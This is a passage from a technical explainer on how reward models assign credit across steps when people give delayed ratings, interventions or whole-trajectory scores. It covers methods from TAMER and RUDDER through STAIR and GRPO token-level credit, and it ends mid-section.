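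So TAMER estimates the rating a trainer would give to a step on its own, while Deep TAMER estimates the average rating that tends to follow the step. If the weights add up to 1, we can write the relation between the two losses exactly:

$$L_{\text{Deep}} = L_{\text{TAMER}} + \sum_i c_i\,(\hat r_i - \bar r)^2, \qquad \bar r = \sum_i c_i\,\hat r_i$$

The extra term penalises the model for giving different scores to steps within the same window. This smooths the predictions and prevents a single press from pushing one step to an extreme score, which is what happened to step 5 above. However, it also makes the model score a mistake more like the steps around it.

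The better loss depends on what trainers mean by a rating. TAMER's loss recovers the right scores if each rating refers to one step, the assumed delay distribution is correct and the steps occur in enough different combinations. Warnell and colleagues expect a rating to correspond to several recent steps. Their loss uses the right target if the trainer would give each of those steps the same rating.

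The blurring may not matter much in practice, because the agent only needs to know which action is best. Knox and Stone point out that a model leads to the same behaviour as the trainer's own judgements if both rank the actions in each state in the same order. In the example with two kinds of step, Deep TAMER still ranks carrying above dropping.

### TAMER in Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested the credit weights with 19 people who trained Mountain Car agents. Each step lasted about 0.15 seconds, so the 0.4-second window spread each press over three or four steps, and no step received more than 0.375 of its credit.

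Each trainer taught three agents for 20 episodes each, the first for practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They had tuned one version to do well over its first 3 episodes and the other over 20. The TAMER agents beat the first version throughout and the second for five episodes before it caught up. Over the whole run, the TAMER agents accumulated more reward than either version.

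The five best trainers' agents consistently beat both programs, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the version of Sarsa(λ) tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the rest.

The trial shows that people can teach an agent whose steps are too fast to rate one by one. Every TAMER agent in Mountain Car used the credit weights, so the trial did not measure how much they contributed.

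### Deep TAMER in Bowling

Deep TAMER uses a neural network in place of TAMER's linear model. Warnell and colleagues first trained part of the network to compress two game images, totaling 51,200 pixels, into 100 numbers, so that people would have less to teach. The program also stored every rating with its candidate steps and kept training on these ratings between presses.

Bowling ran at about 20 steps per second, so the window from 0.2 to 4 seconds covered 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013. Ratings came roughly once every 25 steps, so a typical step was credited with three of them. Because the weights were equal, the model learned, for each step, something close to the average of the ratings that arrived over the next four seconds.

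This was precise enough to train agents to play Bowling. Nine people practised for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes each. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Two deep reinforcement-learning programs of the time learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such programs still failed after 50 million steps or more.

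Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER, which also failed. Warnell and colleagues think its linear model was too simple for images. Because the two methods used different models as well as different losses, we can't tell from this result which loss assigns credit better. Bowling may also make credit assignment unusually easy. Each throw depends on only a few decisions: where to stand, when to release the ball, and whether to add spin. A throw also takes several seconds, so a rating that covers four seconds will often cover a single throw.

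### DQN-TAMER and simulated raters

With human trainers, nobody knows the true lag of each rating. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) used simulated raters, so the experimenters could set the lags themselves. In one task, an agent had to find its way through a maze on an eight-by-eight grid. The simulated rater gave +1 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. Each rating arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The learning program was not given these probabilities and treated all three lags as equally likely.

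Arakawa and colleagues started from a deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learns to predict the total future reward of each action. The DQN received a small penalty for every step and a reward at the goal. They then tried the simplest way of using the ratings, adding each one to the reward of the step during which it arrived. The ratings made the DQN learn faster when they arrived without delay, but with delayed ratings it did only about as well as a DQN that received none.

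The program they proposed, DQN-TAMER, keeps the two sources of information apart. A DQN learns $\hat Q(s,a)$ from the rewards of the maze, and a version of Deep TAMER learns $\hat H(s,a)$ from the ratings. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\alpha_q\,\hat Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\,\hat H(s,a)$$

where $\alpha_h$ shrinks a little at every step. The ratings guide early exploration, and the rewards gradually take over. DQN-TAMER coped best with late and infrequent ratings. When the ratings stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the rewards.

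Arakawa and colleagues conclude that it helps to allow for random delays even if the assumed probabilities are wrong. But the credit weights probably explain little of the improvement. If the program ignores the delay, the right move gets 0.30 of each rating on average, because 30% of ratings arrive on time. With three equal weights, it always gets one third. Weights based on the true probabilities would have raised the average to 0.46 ($0.3^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.1^2$). More likely, DQN-TAMER does better mainly because misplaced ratings cannot corrupt $\hat Q$ and their influence on the agent fades.

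Arakawa and colleagues also taught a small robot car to drive through a real maze, using a person's facial expressions as feedback. The software scored a happy face as +1 and expressions such as anger or disgust as −1. It got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but they report that the car still learned well.

### Interventions that come after the mistake

A person supervising a robot can also take control and show it what to do. This *intervention* implies a bad rating of what the robot was doing, and it also arrives late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek give the example of a self-driving robot that veers off its path. If its supervisor takes over just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path.

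Some methods learn only from what happens once the person has control. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, tested on a robot arm. When the operator takes over, the software records her action and the action the policy had proposed in the same state. Training then pulls the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The pull is strong where the system still estimates a higher future reward for the operator's action, and weaker once the policy proposes something as good.

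Using OHP-RL, the arm learned to press a bell, push a ball and move a bag of sand. Without human help, it succeeded in 100%, 70% and 68% of attempts. The best of five other methods reached 100%, 46% and 66%. In another sandbag test, operators only moved the arm to a safe area instead of towards its goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell to 52%, while the closest competitor's fell to 30%. This suggests that OHP-RL can use rough corrections.

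But the comparison covers only states in which the operator had control. If she takes control two seconds after the arm goes wrong, the policy learns from the comparison how to recover from a bad position. The moves that led there are used only in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the only evidence that they were mistakes is the final success or failure.

### Inferring which steps led to an intervention

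Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, first measured how much harm late interventions do. They trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, a method in which a robot imitates what an expert does after the expert takes over. Another program acted as the expert, so they could control how late it intervened. With equal amounts of data, the humanoid's reward was 4,165 with early interventions, 3,714 with moderately late ones and 3,343 with very late ones.

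An earlier method called EIL labels the last few steps before each intervention as bad. This works only if the delay is short and predictable. If the window is too short, it misses the mistake. When Zhu and colleagues labelled the last 30 steps as bad, the method did poorly, probably because many of those steps were harmless.

Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), doesn't decide in advance which steps were bad. It assumes that the expert assigns a private cost $q_i$ to each step, adds up the costs of the last $w$ steps and takes over when the total passes her tolerance $\alpha$:

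$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} q_i > \alpha$$

A distracted or trusting expert has a high tolerance and intervenes late. A serious error can pass even a high tolerance at once.

Nobody can observe $\alpha$ directly, so Zhu and colleagues asked the experts to grade how late each intervention was. Grade 1 meant a minor mistake, and grade 2 a serious one that would lead to a crash within ten steps. Grade 3 meant only immediate action could prevent the crash, and grade 4 meant it was too late to prevent it. Experts can give these grades after the session. The grades serve the same purpose as an assumed delay distribution, but they come from the experts who made the interventions.

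The method uses the grades to compare segments. If an expert intervened at grade 3, the segment before the intervention cost more than 3. If she watched another segment with a tolerance of 2 and did nothing, that segment cost less than 2, so the first segment cost more. The method makes no comparison when the segment without an intervention had the higher tolerance, because either segment could then have the higher cost. It fits a model of the costs to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, using total costs in place of total rewards.

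Each comparison raises the cost of every step in a segment that led to an intervention and lowers the cost of every step in a segment that didn't. Suppose that in the first segment a car stays in its lane, drifts and then touches the kerb, and the expert takes over. In the second, it stays in its lane for all three steps. The comparison raises the cost of staying in the lane once and lowers it three times, but it only raises the cost of drifting, which occurs only in the first segment. After many comparisons, the steps that occur mainly in segments that led to interventions should have high costs.

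The comparisons alone were not enough, so Zhu and colleagues also added random errors to the experts' actions and trained the model to predict a cost equal to the size of each error. They then trained the policy to imitate the experts where expert actions were available, and to keep predicted costs low everywhere.

Human experts supervised simulated cars in three traffic tasks. The largest effect was on a busy four-lane highway:

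| Method | What it learns from the steps before an intervention | Distance travelled | Runs that ended in a crash or off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Nothing | 510 | 85% |
| EIL | The last few are bad | 130 | 100% |
| Separate comparisons of segments | Whatever the comparisons imply | 513 | 83% |
| LfDI with rough tolerance labels | Costs, from imprecise grades | 706 | 58% |
| LfDI | Costs, from the experts' grades | 928 | 34% |

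In the row with rough labels, Zhu and colleagues replaced each grade with the tolerance they had asked the expert to aim for. Performance dropped considerably, which shows how much the grades matter, but it remained better than that of every other method.

LfDI also had data from unsupervised drives, in which every crash automatically counted as grade 4. Without these drives, the cars travelled 833 units and 50% of runs ended early, so the extra data does not explain the whole lead. When Zhu and colleagues removed the training on random errors, 99% of runs ended early.

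Gains were smaller on the other tasks. At a roundabout, cars trained with LfDI completed 72% of their runs, against 65% for the next best method. At an intersection, they completed about as many runs as cars trained with other methods, but fewer of their runs ended early (40%, against 44% to 46%). For the humanoid, with only 150 interventions, LfDI's lead over the next best method was well within one standard deviation.

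The highway result is a good reason to ask people how late they were, but it depends on the assumption that segments the expert didn't grade were acceptable. If a distracted expert misses a mistake altogether, LfDI treats the segment as a good example.

### Reading a correction backwards

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, infers the faults that came before an intervention without asking for ratings. The data are 876 usable corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and moved objects. Each correction records the arm's path up to the intervention, the path it had planned to take next and the path the person chose instead.

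Wang turns each record into comparisons. Some compare the corrected path with the planned one, on the assumption that the person preferred her own. Others compare moments *before* the intervention, under one of two hypotheses:

- **Steady decline.** The person's opinion of the situation fell from each moment to the next until she intervened.
- **Peak and drop.** Her opinion rose while the robot made progress, reached a peak and then fell until she intervened.

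The time of the peak is unknown, so the program estimates it. It first guesses a peak time for each correction, then fits a model of the person's opinion to the resulting comparisons, then uses the model to find a better peak time for each correction. It repeats the last two steps until the peak times stop changing.

Wang couldn't check the results against people's real opinions, so the tests instead measured how well the program could infer where the person wanted the object to go and predict how soon she would intervene. These results are from the tests Wang used to choose settings. *KL divergence* measures the mismatch between the inferred goal and the true one, and zero means they match exactly.

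| Comparisons used for training | Error in the goal (KL divergence) | Error in the time of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path against planned path, as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path against planned path, moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before the intervention, steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before the intervention, peak and drop | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

People's actions after taking over were the best guide to their goal, while the steps beforehand best predicted when they would intervene. In the final comparison, a model that combined moment-by-moment corrections with steady decline did about as well on each task as the better of the two alone. It also worked for people whose data was not used to train it.

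Steady decline did better than peak and drop on both tests, although peak and drop seems more realistic. Comparing only neighbouring moments also worked better than comparing all earlier moments with all later ones. Wang suggests that an intervention is better evidence of recent changes than of the order of everything that came before.

These opinions are about situations, which is not quite the same as blame for an action. Suppose someone takes over from the box-carrying robot in step 6. Under steady decline, step 5 must be worse than step 4. The situation is worse in step 5 because the box is on the floor by then, but the robot made the mistake in step 4. To find the mistake, a developer should look for the largest fall in the model's score rather than the lowest score. If the robot had already begun to pick up the box in step 5, the recovery would count as a further decline under both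 hypotheses.

The evidence for Wang's method is also less direct than the evidence for LfDI. The training procedure used the true goals, so inferring goals correctly on new corrections doesn't show that the model learned what people value. Wang did not train a robot on the learned scores, and whether they would reduce the number of corrections people have to make is untested.

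## One rating for a whole stretch of behaviour

A developer who has matched a rating to the right stretch of behaviour still doesn't know which steps led to it. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, give the example of a self-driving car. A person asked to score every action in every situation might refuse, or take too long to be useful, but could reasonably give one score per drive. Efroni and colleagues assume that this score is the sum of the rewards for all steps in the drive, plus some noise, and that the developer has a full record of the steps. The task is to estimate the rewards for individual steps from these scores.

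### Recovering step rewards from sums

The usual loss compares each rating $R_k$ with the sum of the predicted rewards in trajectory $k$:

$$L_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k \Big(R_k - \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

This is TAMER's loss with a credit weight of 1 for every step, so a step's timing no longer affects its weight. Any information about single steps must come from differences between trajectories.

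Suppose a robot's work consists of good steps worth $g$ and bad steps worth $b$. A trajectory with three good steps and one bad step gets a rating of 1, and a trajectory with two of each gets −2:

$$3g + b = 1, \qquad 2g + 2b = -2$$

The second equation gives $b = -1-g$. Substituting this into the first gives $2g = 2$, so $g = 1$ and $b = -2$. The two ratings therefore determine the value of a good step and of a bad step, even though nobody rated the steps individually.

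Suppose every trajectory contains three good steps for each bad one. Every rating then gives the same equation, $3g+b=1$. The values $g=1$ and $b=-2$ fit it, but so do $g=0$ and $b=1$, or $g=b=0.25$. More ratings of such trajectories would repeat the equation, so they would not narrow down the values.

The general condition uses a table $D$ with one row per trajectory and one column per kind of step, where each entry counts how often that kind of step occurs. The ratings determine all step rewards if no column is a weighted sum of the others. Efroni and colleagues estimate the rewards with

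$$\hat r = (D^{\top}D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^{\top}R$$

where $R$ lists the ratings, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the formula solvable when the condition fails. The formula then returns an answer without any warning that the data didn't determine it. With the three-to-one data and a tiny $\lambda$, it gives 0.3 for a good step and 0.1 for a bad one. The model predicts every rating correctly, but it would give a trajectory of four bad steps 0.4 instead of −8.

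This mistake does no harm as long as the robot keeps to the three-to-one mixture, but training is supposed to change what the robot does. Efroni and colleagues therefore add a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward, which steers the agent towards policies whose mixture of steps the existing ratings cover poorly. They prove that the average shortfall from the best policy then shrinks towards zero as ratings accumulate. The best version of this method requires too much computation to be practical, so they also offer a less demanding one that explores by adding random variation to the estimated rewards, though its guarantee is weaker. Both proofs assume a finite list of states and actions, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

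Mixtures that differ only slightly are nearly as troublesome as identical ones. If one 100-step trajectory has 25 bad steps and another has 26, their correct ratings are 25 and 22, using the same step values as before. If the rater gives the first trajectory 26 instead of 25, an error of 4%, the estimated value of a bad step moves from −2 to −2.74. More ratings can average out this kind of error if raters err in both directions.

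*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a set-up in which a person watches a trajectory and puts it in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". People don't usually give a sum of rewards. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) connects such classes to step rewards by adding up the model's predicted rewards over a segment and rescaling the total to between 0 and 1. The developer then sets the boundaries between classes so that the model assigns each class as often as the raters did. The same paper also trains the model by regression on the ratings, because a classifier ignores how far apart the classes are.

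### Return decomposition

The total reward of a trajectory is called its *return*, and dividing it among the steps is called *reward redistribution*. The loss above takes a lot of compute for long trajectories. If an agent takes 1,000 steps, the reward model has to score all of them to learn from a single rating.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, reduce the cost by sampling. For each update, their method picks $K$ of the trajectory's $T$ steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards and multiplies the result by $T/K$ to estimate the total. The estimate is right on average, but it varies with the choice of steps, and this variation adds a term to the loss for each trajectory:

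$$L_K = L_{\text{sum}} + T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$ is the variance of the predicted rewards within the trajectory. The extra term penalises uneven scores, like the one in Deep TAMER's loss, and disappears when $K=T$. When $K=1$, the loss is the same as Deep TAMER's with equal credit weights, apart from a constant factor, and the model learns to predict, for each step, the average per-step rating of the trajectories that contain it.

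The table applies each version to the four-step trajectories above, assuming that the two types are equally common.

| Steps sampled | Good step | Bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | −0.46 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.32 | −0.86 | 1.17 |
| All 4 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 3.00 |

All four versions rank the steps correctly, but sampling fewer steps makes the steps' estimated rewards more similar. In this example the penalty only makes the estimates worse, because the ratings already determine the correct rewards. In practice, as Ren and colleagues point out, there are far fewer ratings than steps, so many sets of step rewards fit the ratings and some are useless for training. The penalty then selects the set whose rewards vary least. In the three-to-one case it would give every step 0.25.

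Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots learning to walk or run, with trajectories of up to 1,000 steps. They hid the step rewards and gave the agent only the total at the end. With samples of 64 steps, agents generally learned faster and ended up with better policies than agents trained with four earlier methods. At that sample size, the penalty has about 1.5% of the strength it has when a single step is sampled. A version without the penalty did worse on most tasks. Samples larger than 64 steps helped noticeably only in the task with the longest trajectories.

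In these tests, the simulator calculated a reward for each step and the total was the exact sum of those rewards, so the method's main assumption held by construction. The results support the method's efficiency under that condition, but they don't show how well it works with human scores.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) splits the return differently. It trains an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network with a memory, to predict the final return from the trajectory so far. Each step's reward is the change in this prediction at that step.

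Suppose an agent gets one point if it fetches a key and opens a door. At the start the network predicts 0.2, because the agent usually fails. The prediction rises to 0.9 when the agent picks up the key and to 1 when the door opens. Each step is rewarded by the change in the prediction, so picking up the key earns 0.7 and opening the door earns 0.1. The initial 0.2 makes up the rest of the point. As *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains in its reimplementation of RUDDER, the intermediate predictions cancel when these changes are added, so the step rewards sum to the final prediction.

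The network can also learn to predict the return from the last state alone. For example, if that state records that the agent is carrying a key, the step in which the agent picked up the key may get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". A network whose input is the changes between states avoids this problem, because the key then appears in the input only when the agent picks it up.

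Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that how the return is split across steps doesn't change the best policy, as long as the step rewards of every trajectory add up to its actual return. A poor split only slows learning. This guarantee requires a true return for every trajectory, but when people supply the ratings, most trajectories go unrated. The network must predict the returns of unrated trajectories, and its errors can change which policy is best.

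RUDDER also solves a different credit problem from TAMER. The 0.7 for picking up the key measures how much the pickup improved the agent's chances under its current policy. Once the agent fetches the key almost every time, the prediction at the start will be close to 0.9 and the same pickup will earn almost nothing. The step rewards are therefore useful for training this agent at its current stage, but they aren't a record of what the rater values.

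On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods, and on Atari games it improved scores most where rewards came late. It did less well in the tests with simulated robots. Ren and colleagues, who were comparing RUDDER with their own method, attribute this to the difficulty of predicting returns over long trajectories and to RUDDER's need for fresh data from the current policy.

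### When the rater doesn't add up

A rater may also judge a trajectory by its worst moment. Suppose she gives each trajectory the value of its worst step. The trajectory with one bad step and the trajectory with two then both get −2, and the equations become

$$3g + b = -2, \qquad 2g + 2b = -2$$

The only solution is −0.5 for both kinds of step, so the model fits the ratings perfectly but assigns the same value to good and bad steps. A flawless trajectory would expose the error, because it would be rated 1 but the model would predict −2, and no other pair of values fits all three ratings. A developer should therefore include some very good and very bad trajectories in the data and check whether the summed step values still match the ratings.

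Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, allow the value of a step to depend on what came before. They start from *multiple-instance learning*, in which a program sees labels only for "bags" of items and has to learn about the items inside. Here a trajectory is the bag and its steps are the items. Unlike the items in a simple bag, the steps have an order, and the rater remembers earlier ones. The model therefore carries a hidden state $h$ from step to step:

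$$R = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The hidden state can represent something in the world that the agent's sensors miss, such as whether the agent is carrying a key. It can also represent the rater's mood or a bias in her memory. The program has to use only the ratings of whole trajectories to jointly learn the step rewards $r$ and the rule $\delta$ for updating the hidden state.

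Early and colleagues compared four models on five tasks. In one task, an agent earns rewards for time spent in a treasure zone, but only if it has first collected a key from another zone. The recorded state contains only the agent's position, so a model without memory can't distinguish a visit with the key from a visit without it. The table gives the mean squared errors for this task.

| Model | Error in the rating | Error in the step rewards |
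|---|---|---|
| Scores each step separately and adds up | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Predicts the rating from an LSTM's memory, then takes differences | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Scores each step from the memory and adds up | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Scores each step from the memory and the step itself, and adds up | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The second model, which obtains step rewards by taking differences as RUDDER does, predicted the ratings best. But its step rewards varied a lot between runs, and on average they were hardly better than those of the model without memory. Early and colleagues suggest that this is because the differences themselves are never checked during training. A developer who chose between the models by their accuracy on held-out ratings, the obvious test, would have chosen the wrong one here.

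They then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them the model's hidden state as an extra input, so that an agent could tell whether it had the key and plan accordingly. The fourth model produced the best agents. In a simulated moon landing where the craft had to touch down, wait for 50 steps, take off again and hover, only agents trained with this model reliably learned to hover.

Early and colleagues also swapped some of the ratings between trajectories. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% before the fourth model did as badly as the model without memory had done on clean data.

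All these ratings came from formulas, and Early and colleagues knew in advance that two numbers of hidden state would be enough. Nobody knows how many numbers it takes to describe what a person remembers of a two-minute video. A larger hidden state could fit the person's ratings better, but it would also give the model more ways to explain each rating, making the step rewards harder to determine.

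*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) treats the reward as a function of the entire trajectory instead of dividing the rating among steps. This function can capture any dependence on earlier steps that the trajectory's features describe. However, the best policy may then have to base its actions on the whole history instead of the current state, and the agent gets no reward until the end of the trajectory.

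*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also uses multiple-instance learning, but replaces the sum with a rule closer to that of the rater who judges by the worst moment. Each bag contains every opening part of a trajectory, and the whole trajectory counts as faulty if any of these parts is faulty. The parts overlap heavily, since each contains all the shorter ones. A model could predict every rating correctly using only the last part, which is the complete trajectory, without learning where the fault lies. The key task has the same problem in a less extreme form.

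### Short clips from different stages

Asking people about shorter stretches of behaviour leaves less credit to divide among the steps in each one, but a single state rarely contains enough to judge. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that people compare short clips almost as fast as single states, and that the clip comparisons are considerably more helpful. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, adds that people find it hard to say whether a single action is good when the robot has many joints and a body unlike their own.

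The same condition for recovery applies to comparisons as to ratings, except that the data are now differences between two clips. A comparison gives no information about a kind of step that occurs the same number of times in both clips.

Short clips can also cause a problem when a task has several stages, because the two clips being compared may show different stages. To open a window, for example, a robot arm has to grasp the handle and then pull it. If one clip shows the arm reaching for the handle and the other shows it pulling, even a confident answer from the rater gives little information about whether the arm is reaching well. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) call this *stage misalignment* in *STAIR*.

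People watched pairs of 20-step clips of an expert policy opening a window and judged which clip did more for the task. They tended to choose the one from later in the attempt, so they could prefer a clumsy clip to a more skilful one from earlier.

If this preference is strong enough to settle every comparison between stages, only pairs from the same stage show which action is better. If there are $N$ stages and the developer picks pairs at random, about one pair in $N$ comes from the same stage, so she needs roughly $N$ times as many comparisons. Luan and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task that has 101 stages and five actions in each. Fewer than 1% of random pairs in this task come from the same stage, and a model trained only on same-stage pairs learned better policies.

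They also claim that matching stages greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed when people have no preference between stages, but the proof appears to contain a counting error. With two stages and two actions in each, there are 24 ways to rank the four actions, and 6 of them put both pairs in the right order. The proof counts only 2. With the correct number, the argument no longer shows that random pairs need more comparisons. The case for matching stages therefore rests on the argument about biased raters and on the experiments.

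In practice nobody tells the program where one stage ends and the next begins. STAIR estimates this from how easily the current policy gets from one state to another. For states $x$ and $y$, it defines the *temporal distance*

$$d(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid y)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of being in $y$ at a later time after starting from $x$, with near times counting more than distant ones. A network learns these distances by telling pairs of states from the same trajectory apart from pairs that come from different trajectories. The distance between two clips is the average of four temporal distances: start to start, end to end, and the start of each clip to the end of the other.

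The program then scores each candidate pair of clips:

$$\text{score} = (c_1 - d_{\text{stage}})(c_2 + u)$$

Here $d_{\text{stage}}$ is the distance between the clips and $u$ measures how much several copies of the reward model disagree about which clip the rater will prefer. Both lie between 0 and 1, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. With $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0.5$, a pair with distance 0.2 and disagreement 0.6 scores 0.88. A pair with distance 0.9 and disagreement 0.9 scores only 0.14, although the models disagree about it more. The rater sees the pairs with the highest scores.

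Luan and colleagues compared STAIR with PEBBLE, an earlier method that selects pairs by disagreement alone. The table gives the success rates of a simulated arm learning to open a door.

| Comparisons | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

The advantage is largest when comparisons are scarce, though with 500 comparisons the results of both methods varied widely. STAIR also beat four other recent methods on tasks with several stages and did about as well as they did on tasks without obvious stages, such as running.

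A script made these comparisons by adding up the true rewards in each clip. Mismatched stages didn't make it less accurate, so the gains come from more informative pairs. Real raters might benefit more, because they would also find the questions easier to answer. In a separate study, people more often judged that both clips in a pair showed the same stage for STAIR's pairs than for PEBBLE's, but the door-opening results don't measure whether people would compare STAIR's pairs more reliably.

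Comparing only clips from the same stage would create a new ambiguity. Adding 5 points to every step in which the arm reaches for the handle wouldn't change comparisons between two equally long reaching clips or between two pulling clips. But a robot trained on these rewards could earn more by reaching forever than by opening the window. The theory rules this out by assuming that every action leads to the next stage. Outside the theory, a developer should keep some comparisons between stages so that the reward model learns how much to reward progress. STAIR gives such pairs a low priority but doesn't exclude them.

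### How long a segment should be

When people rate a robot live, the length of the segments also determines how often a late rating lands in the wrong one. Suppose the software divides a session into segments of $L$ seconds and files each press under the segment in progress when it arrives. The rater responds $d$ seconds after the event, and $d$ is shorter than $L$. If the event happens $u$ seconds into its segment, the press arrives at $u+d$. It lands in the next segment if $u$ is greater than $L-d$, that is, if the event falls in the last $d$ seconds. When events are spread evenly over the segment, the probability of this is

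$$P(\text{wrong segment}) = \frac{d}{L}$$

With a lag of one second, 20% of ratings fall in the wrong segment if segments last five seconds, and 50% if they last two. At 50%, the segment after a mistake receives as many complaints as the segment containing the mistake. If the lag varies but always stays below $L$, the same formula holds with the average lag in place of $d$.

Longer segments reduce this error, but each rating then covers more steps. The table uses a one-second lag and Mountain Car's 0.15-second steps.

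| Segment length | Ratings in the wrong segment | Steps per rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 50% | 13 |
| 5 s | 20% | 33 |
| 10 s | 10% | 67 |
| 20 s | 5% | 133 |

Lengthening segments from two seconds to five reduces error by 30 percentage points and adds 20 steps, while lengthening them from 10 seconds to 20 reduces error by only 5 points and adds 66 steps. If the harm from spreading credit across a segment grows in proportion to its length $L$, the best length grows with the square root of the rater's lag, so segments should be twice as long for a rater who is four times slower.

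Long segments also resemble one another more than short ones do. If a quarter of all steps are bad and they occur independently, the share of bad steps has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points in segments of 4 steps, but only 4 points in segments of 100. People who rate on a fixed scale, such as one to five, will therefore give most long segments much the same score. The developer again has mixtures that hardly differ, so small errors in the ratings cause large errors in the step rewards.

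It is therefore better to correct the lag before choosing the segment length. If the software moves every press back by $s$ seconds, $d$ in the formula becomes the average distance between the true lag and $s$. Suppose half the presses come after 0.5 seconds and the other half after 1.5. A one-second shift leaves every press half a second off. The share of misfiled ratings then falls from 20% to 10% for five-second segments and from 50% to 25% for two-second ones. Some of the misfiled ratings now land in the previous segment instead of the next.

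The formula fails when events cluster near a boundary. If a segment ends whenever the robot crashes, every complaint about a crash arrives in the next segment, however long the segments are. The software can prevent this by waiting a few seconds before starting the next segment and assigning any press during that pause to the segment that just ended.

Recorded clips avoid the trade-off. When a rater watches a clip and then answers a question about it, the software links her answer to that clip however long she takes, so the clips can be as short as she is able to judge. This takes more of her time, because she has to answer a question about every clip, whereas a live rater can watch the robot at full speed and press a button only when something goes wrong.

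## One rating for a whole answer, conversation or agent run

When a person compares two chatbot answers, each answer is a segment of several hundred tokens, and a thumbs-down at the end of a conversation may cover twenty answers. Recovering step rewards from totals requires the same kinds of step to appear in different combinations, but a language model seldom writes the same sentence twice. A reward model therefore has to infer what a rater disliked in one answer from similar sentences in others.

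### The same credit for every word

Most training makes no attempt to find out which words earned a score. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and each gets a score. The *advantage* of answer $k$ compares its score $R_k$ with those of the whole group:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. In the notation of Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, the resulting update is

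$$A_k \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy gave to token $y_t$ after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens. A positive advantage makes every token of the answer more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely.

Suppose a user asks how to look after a basil plant. The policy writes four answers, two of which falsely say that basil survives frost. The reward model scores those two 0 and the other two 1.

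| Answer | What its sentences are about | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunlight, watering, frost (false) | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Sunlight, watering, pinching off flowers | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Sunlight, pinching off flowers, frost (false) | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Watering, pinching off flowers, plant food | 1 | +1 |

The advantages sum to −2 for the frost sentence and +1 each for the sentences on watering, pinching and plant food. The sunlight sentence gets −1, although its advice was good, because two of the three answers that included it also included the false claim about frost. With many more answers this error would average out, unless the policy nearly always produces the frost and sunlight sentences together.

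A mistake can also earn credit. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database query that had the right format and ran without errors but selected the wrong column. Software gave a separate reward for each of these points. The rewards added up to a positive total, so training made the whole query more likely, including the wrong column. The same can happen when a person likes an answer for its tone and completeness despite one false sentence.

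Zhai and colleagues assigned the reward from each automatic check to the tokens it concerned. They ran the answer through the policy again with and without the information behind the check, such as the correct query, and gave more of the reward to tokens whose predicted probabilities changed. Average accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.6% for a smaller model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a larger one. A rater's written reason for her rating might be used in place of the information behind a check, but Zhai and colleagues tested only automatic checks.

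The problem grows with the length of the run. Zhang describes an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and then takes dozens of correct actions, which get the same penalty as the mistake.

### Two places to refine credit

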